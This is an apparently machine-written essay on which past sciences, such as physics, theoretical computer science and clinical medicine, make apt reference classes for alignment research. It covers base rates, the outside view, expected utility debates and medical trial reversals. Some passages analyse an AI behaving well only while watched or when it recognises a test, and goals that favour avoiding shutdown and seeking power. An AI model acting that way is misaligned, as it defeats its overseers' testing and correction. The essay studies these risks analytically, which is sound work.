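# Choosing a reference class for alignment research among past sciences

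## What it means to compare alignment research with a past science

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. The field is young, and people who disagree about its prospects often argue by comparing it to an older science. Those who expect a few mathematically gifted people to solve the problem cite physics, while those who distrust elegant theories cite medicine, where many plausible ideas have failed when tested. Both groups are using a set of past cases, usually called a reference class, to predict how a new case will go, and much of their disagreement is over which class to use.

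### What alignment researchers do

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people use the word "alignment" for quite different concerns, and that they need to separate these before anyone can measure the trade-offs between them. For a comparison with past sciences, the most important difference between these concerns is how researchers check their results.

Empirical alignment researchers check their claims largely by experiments on existing models. A team might build a "model organism", an AI model deliberately trained to have a flaw, then test whether a detection method finds it. Alignment theorists seek general claims about agents, goals or learning that are meant to hold for systems nobody has built yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, claimed that a very wide range of final goals would give an agent reason to preserve itself and gather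 resources. Alex Turner and colleagues later proved theorems in this spirit for Markov decision processes, a simple mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions step by step. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most rearranged variants of any given goal favour such behaviour.

Anyone with the training can check that proof, but no proof can settle whether the theorem tells us much about a real neural network. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls work "conceptual research" when experiments and formal proofs can do little to check it, so people have to rely on thinking about it. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism. Only some alignment theory is conceptual in this sense.

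Empirical alignment research also depends on conceptual judgment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that nobody can safely put a very advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as a model's score on a test of honesty, and then have to judge how much the score implies about the thing they care about. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* found very different figures for how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed, and argued that ordinary science depends on conceptual progress far more than Carlsmith allows. That seems right, and it makes the difference between empirical and conceptual work one of degree.

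### One case, many classes

A forecast from past sciences has the form of a statistical syllogism:

- A proportion *x* of the members of class F have property G.
- This case is a member of F.
- So the probability that this case has G is *x*.

F is the reference class and *x* is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome within the class. The second premise creates the reference class problem, because it is true of far too many classes. In 1876, John Venn asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, was to live to sixty-one. People with tuberculosis, Englishmen and fifty-year-old men die at different rates, and Smith belongs to all three groups.

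The best-known advice on choosing a reference class comes from Hans Reichenbach (1938), in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of *Experience and Prediction*. He recommends using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, this means using the death rate among men of forty with tuberculosis. A careful doctor will order an X-ray and narrow the class further. Narrowing is useful only if it changes the probability, so there is no reason to restrict the class to patients whose names begin with the same letter.

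Reichenbach favors narrower reference classes because they produce more correct predictions. If an event happens in half the cases of a class, someone who always bets on it will be right 50% of the time. Suppose the class can be split into two equal parts, and the event happens in a quarter of the cases in the first part and three quarters in the second. Someone who bets against the event in the first part and for it in the second will be right 75% of the time.

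Narrowing a reference class leaves fewer cases from which to estimate a reliable rate. In an invented example, a historian lists 20 past fields and finds that 14 of them reached an accepted theory within 50 years. Eight of the 20 could not run experiments, and 3 of those 8 reached one in that time. Four of the 8 were also small, and 2 of those 4 reached one in that time.

| Class (invented data) | Fields | Reached an accepted theory | Base rate | 95% interval |
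|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past fields | 20 | 14 | 70% | 46–88% |
| Could not experiment | 8 | 3 | 38% | 9–76% |
| Could not experiment and were small | 4 | 2 | 50% | 7–93% |

A new field that is small and cannot experiment belongs to all three classes. As the class narrows, the forecast for that field drops from 70% to 38% and then rises to 50%, and each forecast is based on fewer past fields. The last column gives the range of underlying rates consistent with the data, treating the fields as independent draws. For the four-field class, that range includes almost every possible rate, and a different outcome in one field would move the base rate by 25 points.

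Reichenbach's own test gives a hint about when to stop dividing the fields into narrower classes. Betting on success for all 20 fields gets 14 right. Betting on success only for those that could experiment, and on failure for the rest, gets 16 right, because 11 of the 12 that could experiment succeeded and 5 of the 8 that couldn't did not. Splitting those 8 again by size still leaves the total at 16. So the ability to experiment looks relevant. The list gives no such evidence for size, but with so few fields, size could matter a great deal without the list showing it.

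A historian might have good figures for fields that could not experiment and for small fields, but none for small fields that could not experiment. The common view, following Reichenbach, is that the historian may then draw no inference. Thorn disputes this in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. The dispute matters for comparing alignment research with past sciences, because alignment research has several unusual features at once and few past fields had all of them.

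Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem troubles every account of probability worth having, not only accounts like Reichenbach's, which define a probability as a frequency in a class. Versions of the rival accounts, including those that treat probability as a logical relation, a physical tendency or a degree of belief, face their own form of it. On Hájek's view, the versions that escape the problem do so by offering too little guidance. For example, if a probability is just someone's degree of belief, and the beliefs need only be consistent with one another, then nothing favours 70% over 38%.

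Hájek offers a partial solution, which is to treat conditional probability as basic. Smith then has no unconditional probability of reaching sixty-one, only a probability given that he is consumptive, another given that he is English, and so on. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the true one, but it leaves open the question people had about which one to act on.

Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem because they make so many predictions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who predicts many cases at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. That limit applies to alignment research, which is an individual case.

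### The outside view

The standard argument for using reference classes despite these difficulties comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people who ignore reference classes make poor predictions.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how much longer a finished draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Until Kahneman asked, Fox had not connected any of this with his own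 estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took eight years, and the education ministry never used it.

An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, and an outside view is one based on the record of similar cases. Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, so that one case is weak evidence for the outside view. The general argument is that a plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely, and a planner who thinks through the plan will not add them all up, whereas the record of past projects already reflects them.

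Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, turned this into a procedure. The forecaster picks a reference class, works out how outcomes were distributed in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case in hand, judges how predictable such cases are, and then pulls the intuitive estimate towards the class average. The less predictable the cases, the harder the pull. In symbols:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

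Here *r* runs from 0, where knowledge of the case doesn't help predict the outcome, to 1, where it allows perfect prediction. With the textbook team's guess of two years, a class average of eight and a half years (the middle of Fox's range), and an *r* of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the corrected estimate is 7.2 years.

Kahneman and Tversky recognised that choosing a reference class involves a trade-off. To predict a novel's sales, one could use all novels, which provide plenty of data but vary widely, or the same author's earlier books, which are more similar but few. They also identified problems for which hardly any relevant past cases exist, such as predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. That is a forecast about research, and it closely resembles predicting when someone will solve alignment.

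A person who says that alignment research is unlike anything before it might be right, but they might also be making a common mistake. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) reports that decision makers strongly tend to treat their problems as unique. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that changing the question can help. For example, two very different engineering projects can be compared by the percentage each went over budget, even though their costs are hard to compare. Similarly, there may be no useful reference class for "when will someone solve alignment?" but a tolerable one for "how often did a young field's confident theories survive their first serious test?"

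### Four uses of a comparison

People compare alignment research with a past science to make forecasts, choose methods, warn of a kind of error, or decide how much trust a result deserves. The best comparison for one purpose can be a poor one for another.

A forecast needs many cases, including failures. The sciences that come to mind first are the ones that succeeded, so a reference class built from memory will have too high a base rate of success.

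Choosing methods requires much less from a comparison than forecasting does. One field is enough if its researchers had similar difficulty getting evidence and found a way around it, and the field's overall record hardly matters. Many findings in psychology have failed to replicate, which makes it a discouraging model for a forecast. Alignment researchers can still learn from its use of preregistration, the practice of committing to an analysis before seeing the data.

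A warning also needs only one case, because one case shows that an error is possible. Bowkis and colleagues use physics to warn that a whole field of very able people can share a mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, though they had little evidence for it. It took Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to make them give it up.

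Physics recovered, though, and went on to quantum mechanics and general relativity. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to how easily physicists can test their hypotheses, and they note that error correction works less well in psychology, where testing is harder. In alignment, they argue, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone caught the error. If they are right, alignment researchers can draw warnings from physics but would be misled if they used it to forecast how their own field will develop. Warnings are easy to find, since the history of science contains an example of nearly every blunder. A warning is worth heeding when the cause of the old error is also present in the new case.

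The last use is to decide how far to trust a new result. The natural reference class for that is past results that people checked in the same way, whatever their field. Carlsmith sorts research by how it is checked. In some work, the main question is whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, in which he includes mathematics, people ask whether the data fit the hypothesis or whether the proof is correct, and humanity has a pretty good record of answering. In conceptual research, its record of reaching agreement is much weaker. Two alignment papers can therefore belong to different classes if one reports an experiment on a model organism and the other argues about what a superintelligent agent would want.

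People often misunderstand each other because they mix up these uses. For example, one person mentions the aether to warn that researchers in a field can fool themselves, and another replies that physics turned out very well. The reply is true, but it treats the warning as a forecast that the field will fail.

### The candidate fields

People who think general mathematical claims can be made before experiments and still hold tend to compare alignment research with physics and theoretical computer science. Those who prefer the comparison with clinical medicine expect treatments to fail often in practice, even when there is a convincing explanation of why they should work. A third candidate is fields that were still pre-paradigmatic, meaning that they had competing schools and no paradigm. "Paradigm" is Thomas Kuhn's term for the shared theories, model solutions and standards that guide researchers'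 choice of problems.

Another reference class is the set of fields that could not run decisive experiments, which are tests whose result makes nearly all informed people drop one of two rival theories. This group includes archaeology and palaeontology, which are historical sciences in both senses of the term. *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (Cleland 2001) uses the term for sciences that study the past and explain what we observe now by causes that nobody can replay in a laboratory, such as whatever killed the dinosaurs. In the broader sense, a historical science is any science with a history to learn from, which includes physics as well as archaeology. People who compare alignment research with past sciences generally mean the broader sense.

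The remaining option is to match each part of alignment research with the past work it most resembles, rather than look for a single reference class for the whole field.

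## The case for physics and theoretical computer science

Physicists have more than once found a short law by studying a few familiar cases, and then seen it hold in places nobody had visited. Isaac Newton's check on gravity is the standard example. Objects near the ground fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/60², or 0.0027 metres per second squared. Its actual acceleration, calculated from the size of its orbit and the length of the month, matches this figure.

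People who compare alignment research with physics want laws of minds like the laws of physics. They expect that nobody will be able to safely test the most dangerous AI systems, which leaves only evidence from weaker ones. They think that without a theory, nobody can tell how much of that evidence will apply to the more dangerous systems.

### Trusting a theory on the first try

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent years on alignment theory, makes this argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Suppose that before making Bob dictator of your country, you make him mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence about what he will do once he commands an army. An AI that behaves well in a laboratory,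 where it has no real chance of seizing power, is in Bob's position. With a good theory of cognition, researchers could work out which laboratory conditions would put the AI in the same state of mind as a real opportunity. But they would then be relying on that theory to predict what the AI would do outside the laboratory, and the theory would get its first real test only when the AI had its first real opportunity to seize power.

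Soares does not think a good theory makes this safe. Newtonian mechanics made accurate predictions for two centuries, but an engineer who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is off by less than a hundredth of a percent at 1% of the speed of light, but at 90% the true energy is more than three times what the formula gives. The early warnings were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Soares advises choosing tasks that require as little as possible from a new theory, as putting a satellite into orbit does from Newtonian mechanics.

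Soares also describes how a mature science of AI would look from outside. Several teams could write by hand small programs that do parts of what trained networks do, and could predict a network's strange failures before anyone ran into them. They would have competing models of how larger systems will think, and officials could follow the scientists' consensus about which to test next. He thinks the field is nowhere near this. He also expects that a better understanding of AI would make systems more capable before it made them safe, and he would rather humanity found another route, such as uploading human minds. Soares therefore treats physics as a standard that alignment research has to meet and currently doesn't, without forecasting that the field will develop as physics did.

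Someone who accepts the standard still has to decide what to work on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, addressed that choice in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue that MIRI published. It is set in a world where engineers can build aircraft but nobody has discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Beth, a researcher, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there. Alfonso, a sceptic, suggests that the pilot keep the Moon in view and steer. Beth's colleagues are trying to work out how to fire an ideal cannonball around a perfectly round, airless Earth so that it never lands. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to reach the Moon by cannon, so he can't see how the problem is relevant.

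With Newton's mechanics, the cannonball problem takes one line. An object moving in a circle of radius *R* at speed *v* needs an inward acceleration of *v*²/*R*, and gravity supplies *g*, so *v* = √(*gR*), or about 7.9 kilometres per second. Beth argues that anyone able to plot a course to the Moon would find this easy, so it is alarming that her whole civilisation cannot do it.

She also works on toy problems because, in a simplified setting, one researcher can state exactly what a design would do and another can show that it wouldn't. An engineer with an enormous flowchart of gears and rudders can always respond to a criticism by saying that *his* rocket won't go wrong in that way. Alfonso accuses her of wanting mathematical certainty about a messy world, which she denies. She thinks current ideas have roughly no chance of reaching the Moon, but that a proof about a rocket in a vacuum could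 lead to a design with some chance.

The dialogue explains the strategy well, but it is poor evidence that the strategy will work. Readers know that Newton's laws exist and are short, but Beth doesn't, and neither does anyone looking for the laws of minds. The laws would also be only a start. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* grants that Newtonian mechanics would help someone trying to reach the Moon for the first time, but adds that many other problems would remain.

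### Is expected utility theory deep?

Yudkowsky does think he has part of the theory already. Expected utility theory describes an agent that attaches a number to each outcome (its utility) and a probability to each way things might go, then picks the action with the highest

expected utility = Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome).

The usual argument for expected utility theory is that agents who depart from it waste resources. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple will pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, hold the same fruit with threepence less. Yudkowsky expects any AI that is good at solving new problems to behave roughly as the theory describes. This is one of his main reasons for expecting alignment to be hard, since an AI that steers effectively towards the wrong outcomes will be dangerous.

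In a long written debate in late 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued over how far to rely on this theory. Ngo asked what successful predictions anyone had made with it. Yudkowsky answered that there are few, because people had already made the same predictions using common sense. For example, the theory predicts that if a regulation stops people from making money in one way, they will look for a way around it. He compared it to Darwin's theory applied to the mind, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. A sceptic dismisses this prediction as obvious, he argued, although no other theory of the mind specifically makes it and organisms could have enjoyed rolling down hills instead. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the Apollo programme, in which brains that had evolved on the savannah got people to the Moon. He thought this was possible because the pattern that made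 those brains effective was simple, and simple patterns carry over to new settings.

Ngo accepted that a theory gets credit for fitting what people already know. But he worried that people have always tended to overestimate how well an elegant theory fits existing data, and that making falsifiable predictions is roughly the only reliable protection. Evolution makes some obvious predictions, but biologists have also drawn many novel ones from it. He thought a theory that supports such strong claims about future AI should also yield new predictions about things we can check today. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that people who decline to reason from them end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo found the missing predictions more worrying because there were only two examples.

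Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He said that if the question were one of thermodynamics, he would tell people they were proposing a perpetual motion machine and the debate would be over, but he claims less than that about AI.

In the online discussion that followed, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was judging a piece of mathematics as though it were an empirical law. People needed to see successful predictions before trusting Newton's theory of gravity, but calculus alone doesn't predict how planets move, so they test whether a particular equation describes the motion. Ngo answered that calculus applies to planets in a precisely defined way, and that nobody had defined nearly as precisely how expected utility applies to a large neural network. He pointed out that fluid dynamics isn't a theory of the economy just because money flows. He wanted advance predictions because they help distinguish a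 precise concept from a suggestive metaphor.

One participant took up the challenge with an example from bacteria. Suppose a bacterium can turn substance A into substance B at some cost in energy, and can also turn B back into A. Running both reactions at once burns energy for nothing, so the cell should switch one of them off. Utility theory generalises this to any number of reactions. At any moment there should be some set of values for all the substances in the cell, energy carriers included, such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The two-reaction case follows directly:

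- If A plus energy turns into B, then B is worth at least as much as A plus the energy.
- If B turns into A, then A is worth at least as much as B.
- Both can hold only if the energy is worth nothing, so a cell that values energy will not run both.

The participant had seen no data on whether this holds and offered it as a forecast. They expected exceptions, since cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly, but each exception should turn out to do something useful. If biologists looked for a use and found none, that would count heavily against the theory. Ngo called this a very useful example and asked for more like it.

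It is a good but modest example. Biochemists already call such loops "futile cycles" and know that cells usually regulate against them, so the new claim is that one set of values will fit a whole network of reactions. Even if that claim is confirmed in organisms, whose waste natural selection has been reducing for billions of years, it would remain unclear whether a few months of training does the same to a neural network. On the narrower question of what outsiders should believe, Ngo has the better argument. Yudkowsky may see a pattern that others miss, but people who can't see it need some way to distinguish him from the many others who have been sure of a grand theory.

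### Data or a theorem

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022) that a field needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress. Quantum computing could progress on theory alone, because people could prove theorems about large quantum computers before anyone had built one. For years, alignment research seemed to him to have neither experiments nor such a theory, and he feared that a field with nothing to correct it would work on whatever its leaders declared important. He changed his mind when systems such as GPT-3 gave researchers something to experiment on.

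In *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), Aaronson described the field's progress as amazing but "almost entirely empirical", with researchers trying things and publishing bar charts. He worried that methods which merely happen to work will stop working against a superintelligence. He admitted that, after a few years of looking, he had no systematic account of what theorists could do about this, only a collection of promising problems.

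An older success shows what he is hoping for. In the 1980s, computer scientists proved limits on how often a learned rule will go wrong on new cases. In the simplest version, a learner chooses from *N* possible rules and finds one that fits all *m* of its training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new cases is at most

(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

With 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, 10,000 examples and δ set at 1%, the limit is 0.74%. People can rely on this limit without understanding how the rule works, but only if the new cases come from the same source as the training examples. An AI that behaves well because it recognises a test, and would behave differently afterwards, breaks that condition. Aaronson therefore suggests treating alignment as the problem of predicting what a model does on inputs unlike any in its training, a problem about which theorists have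 proved far less.

His talk also includes a question that looks much more like the theory that alignment needs. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, posed it, and it is now known as the no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose that a neural network reads 2*n* bits and outputs *n* numbers, and that all-negative outputs represent a catastrophe. If the weights are random, each output is negative about half the time, so an input causes catastrophe with probability about 1 in 2ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so about 2ⁿ of them should be catastrophic. For *n* = 100, that is roughly 10³⁰ catastrophic inputs among 10⁶⁰.

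Testing a trillion inputs would almost certainly fail to distinguish this random network from a safe one, meaning one with no catastrophic inputs, because it would find nothing wrong with either. But a network is extremely unlikely to avoid catastrophe on all 10⁶⁰ inputs by luck, so presumably something in its weights explains why it does. Christiano conjectures that for every safe network, such an explanation exists as a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, and that shows with, say, 99% confidence that the network is safe and not random. (In the language of complexity theory, he conjectures that the problem is in NP.) Finding the evidence might still take a long time.

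If the conjecture is true, researchers who try to explain a network's behaviour from its weights can at least expect that, in cases like this, an explanation exists. Aaronson is sceptical, because he suspects that a network that satisfies such an unlikely condition will by default do so for some inscrutable reason. He still likes the question because it has a definite answer, and we would learn something about how far interpretability can go either way.

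Even posing the question properly took some work, because with many common designs a random network gives nearly the same output whatever the input, which makes the comparison useless. Christiano had originally used random logic circuits to avoid this problem. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar worked out which networks are suitable, at least among those exponentially wider than they are deep. The function each artificial neuron applies to its input must average to zero when the input follows a bell curve. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test, but subtracting the right constant fixes this. By the time of the talk, they had not settled the conjecture itself.

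The conjecture defines catastrophe mathematically, but real catastrophes have no such definition, which is the main weakness of the comparison with theoretical computer science. OpenAI's alignment team had hoped that theorems about interactive proofs, which show how a weak checker can get correct answers from a powerful but untrustworthy prover, would help people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. These theorems apply only to statements in mathematical form. Aaronson asks how one would formalise the statement that an AI will be nice and do what he wants, and suggests that this may be about 90% of the problem. AI systems that prove hard theorems don't remove this difficulty, because someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

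Aaronson's own best-known contribution to AI safety shows the same gap on a small scale. He devised a way to watermark a language model's text by replacing some of the randomness in its word choice with a secret pattern. The model's probabilities stay the same, so the quality of the writing does not suffer, and someone with the key can identify the text with more than 99.9% confidence. Google DeepMind has deployed something very similar. But a student can remove the watermark by asking for the essay in French and running it through a translator, because the mathematics, though correct, does not cover translation.

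### Most goals and most inputs

A theorem can also be correct and relevant but prove less than people take from it, as with the theorems of Turner and colleagues on power-seeking. Suppose an agent can either be shut down or go on to any one of three other end states, and its goal gives each of the four end states a different value. There are 24 ways to arrange those values among the end states, and in 18 of them the best end state is one of the three other than shutdown. So three quarters of the rearranged goals give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever its original goal was.

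The claim that goals favour power-seeking doesn't hold for every goal, since an agent might value shutdown above everything else. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi has suggested reading the claim by analogy with a well-known result about the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The algorithm moves from corner to corner of the space of allowed plans, improving the plan at each step. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it visits every corner, and the number of corners doubles with each added variable. In practice, though, the algorithm is fast, and Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why with smoothed analysis. They showed that adding a little random noise to the numbers in any problem, even the worst, makes the expected number of steps manageable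 for one version of the algorithm. On Shimi's reading, goals that don't favour power-seeking are like the slow problems in that they exist, but nobody should expect to run into one.

The analogy fails because Spielman and Teng add small noise, while the power-seeking theorems rearrange a goal's values. An agent whose goal gives shutdown a value of 10 and everything else 0 will still choose shutdown if each value shifts by up to 0.1 in either direction. Rearranging the values is a much larger change because it can move the 10 to a different end state. The power-seeking theorems therefore show that harmless goals are outnumbered, which is weaker than showing that they are fragile, so a developer who aims for a harmless goal might well hit it.

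Spielman and Teng also had a good reason for adding noise. The numbers in real problems contain small errors, and practitioners had seen the simplex algorithm run quickly for decades. An AI gets its goals from training, which pushes it towards some goals and away from others, rather than from shuffling values. Counting all possible goals is therefore little help in predicting which ones it ends up with.

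### Simple functions and late theories

Shimi has a more general objection to physics as a model for alignment research. A physicist can take a few measurements, guess that they fit a straight line or an inverse-square law, and often find that the guess holds far outside the measured range. This works because the functions in much of physics are simple. Physics problems may be hard in many other ways, but this makes extrapolation easy. If the relation between how developers train an AI and the goals it ends up with is complicated, a taste for elegant equations won't be enough to guess it from a few cases.

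Soares himself expects the inside of a trained network to be a mess of coincidences and hacks. In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky answered that the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple. These views are compatible. The molecules in a gas collide chaotically, but its pressure, volume and temperature obey a short equation. The physics comparison depends on whether goals are like pressure, something simple that emerges from the mess, or are part of the mess, and nobody has shown which is true.

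Thermodynamics is an awkward example for its admirers, however, because it came long after the steam engine. The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses this history to argue that theory usually follows practice, with relativity as a rare exception. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712 and James Watt began improving on it in 1764, both without a theory of heat engines. Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of one in 1824, and Josiah Willard Gibbs gave thermodynamics much of its modern form in the 1870s. On Millidge's account, the engines made the theory possible.

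A defender of theory can reply that thermodynamics was worth the wait. Carnot's reasoning leads to a limit on the efficiency of any heat engine, including those nobody has built yet. The limit is 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, so an engine that runs between boiling water and a room at 20°C can never turn more than about 21% of its heat into work. Alignment theorists would love a result that general, but the history of steam engines gives them little reason to expect one before the systems it describes are running. People could build steam engines for a century without a theory because an exploding boiler killed only those nearby, and everyone else learned from it. If Soares is right about the first critical try, alignment researchers may need their theory earlier than steam engineers had theirs.

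There are better precedents for theory that comes first. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can solve certain problems, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly. Both had an advantage over alignment theorists, because engineers build a computer to match the theorist's definition and repair it if it doesn't match. Developers grow neural networks by training, and no definition exists for the result to match. Shor could also rely on quantum mechanics, which physicists had been testing for decades. Relativity, too, was a smaller leap than it looks, because Einstein started from a very successful theory of electromagnetism.

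So far, deep learning has followed the steam engine's pattern. Researchers trained useful networks first, and theorists then found regularities in how they train. One of the most physics-like results comes from Greg Yang and colleagues, who studied what happens to a network as its layers become infinitely wide. Their theory predicts that, if developers scale the initial weights and learning rates in the right way, the settings that work best for a small network will also work best for a much larger one. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. Their prediction concerns how well a large model will learn, and theorists have no comparable way to predict what such a model will try to do.

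## The case for clinical medicine

Doctors have no general theory that predicts what a new drug will do to a patient, yet they can often find out whether it works. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different remedy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. Chemists did not identify vitamin C until the 1930s.

People who compare alignment research with medicine argue that AI researchers, like doctors, have to repair something they only partly understand. Nobody designed the human body, and developers train neural networks instead of designing them in detail. Medicine's record suggests that researchers can learn which treatments work before they learn why. It also suggests that they will often be wrong, since doctors trusted some useless or deadly treatments for centuries.

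### Who makes the comparison

Few people defend the comparison at length, and most borrow a single practice from medicine. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends staged testing and the reporting of side effects, and also draws lessons from cars and aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve the most advanced models, as American agencies approve drugs and aircraft. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows diagnosis. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he hopes that researchers will one day scan a model for faults, treat it, and scan it again to see whether the treatment worked, as a doctor might with an MRI machine and a drug.

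*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) gives the fullest defence. Jeong, who trained as a physician, argues that medicine's methods suit any complex system whose internal state nobody can observe directly. In Jeong's view, research on the insides of neural networks is about where anatomy was between Vesalius, who published his atlas of the body in 1543, and Virchow, who traced disease to cells in 1858. Researchers can see structures but can't yet reliably diagnose or treat anything. Jeong proposes fifteen subdisciplines to close the gap, and admits that the part about treatment is "entirely theoretical".

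That is a large gap in a medical framework. Doctors had anatomy and elaborate classifications of disease long before they had many treatments that worked, and they kept bleeding their patients despite this knowledge. The better argument for comparing alignment research to medicine is based on how doctors learned to test treatments.

### What a trial adds to judgement

*Once upon a time, inflammation* recounts that Guy Patin, a seventeenth-century dean of the Paris medical school, bled his wife 12 times for pleurisy and his son 20 times for a fever, so he clearly believed in the treatment. A doctor who bleeds every patient will see many of them recover, because people recover from most illnesses anyway, and he can blame the deaths on having started too late. He never sees what would have happened to the same patients without bleeding.

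In the early nineteenth century, the Paris physician Pierre Louis counted deaths among pneumonia patients who had been bled. According to the figures in *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, 18 of the 41 patients first bled within four days died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 first bled later (25%). A reviewer in *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals* found it hard to believe that delaying bleeding could be better, and replied that doctors should weigh cases rather than count them.

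The reviewer's objection to these cases was reasonable. Anyone who died in the first four days could only have been in the early group, and doctors may have bled the sickest patients first. With so few patients, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten. Louis checked whether age or severity explained the difference and concluded that they did not, but he could only check what he had recorded. He also had no unbled patients for comparison, so even with a perfect analysis he could have learned only when to bleed, not whether to bleed at all.

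A randomised trial deals with these objections by using something like a coin toss to decide who gets the treatment. The two groups then differ only by chance in age, severity and everything else, including things nobody thought to record, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce. Counting deaths from the moment of the toss also keeps early deaths from being counted mainly in one group. If neither the patients nor their doctors know who got the real drug, their hopes can't bias the results towards either group.

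Bloodletting died out without this kind of evidence. Drakman (2024), in *The Open Body Closed*, studied 8,807 annual reports by Swedish provincial doctors and concluded that they had bled patients mainly to keep bodily fluids flowing. After the middle of the century, they came to see the body as closed and weakened by blood loss, and they quietly stopped. They were right to stop, but doctors who drop a treatment because it no longer fits their picture of the body could just as easily drop a good one. Alignment researchers run the same risk if they judge a method by how well it fits the current picture of neural networks.

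Modern doctors have far better science to draw on, but many of their established practices still fail when tested. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of original articles in one leading journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than a lesser treatment, 138 (38%) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive. Articles on new practices were favourable much more often, with 756 of 981 (77%) supporting the new practice.

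This is a rare example of an actual base rate for how often confident methods survive a serious test. Researchers are more likely to test a practice that they already doubt, so 40% is not the share of all medical practice that fails. A later study, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), found a lower rate of 24%, or 396 reversals among 1,644 trials of established practices. It included only randomised trials and left out reversals that later systematic reviews had refuted. Even 24% should worry a field in which most methods have never faced a comparable test.

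### Surrogate endpoints and benchmarks

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors could suppress the extra beats with drugs such as encainide and flecainide, and it seemed reasonable to expect these drugs to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths. The *Preliminary report* (1989) says that by March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients and tried the drugs on them. They randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, so a drug had already worked, by the measure doctors used, in every patient they compared. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on a placebo (3.0%). The drugs had multiplied the risk of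 death by about 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

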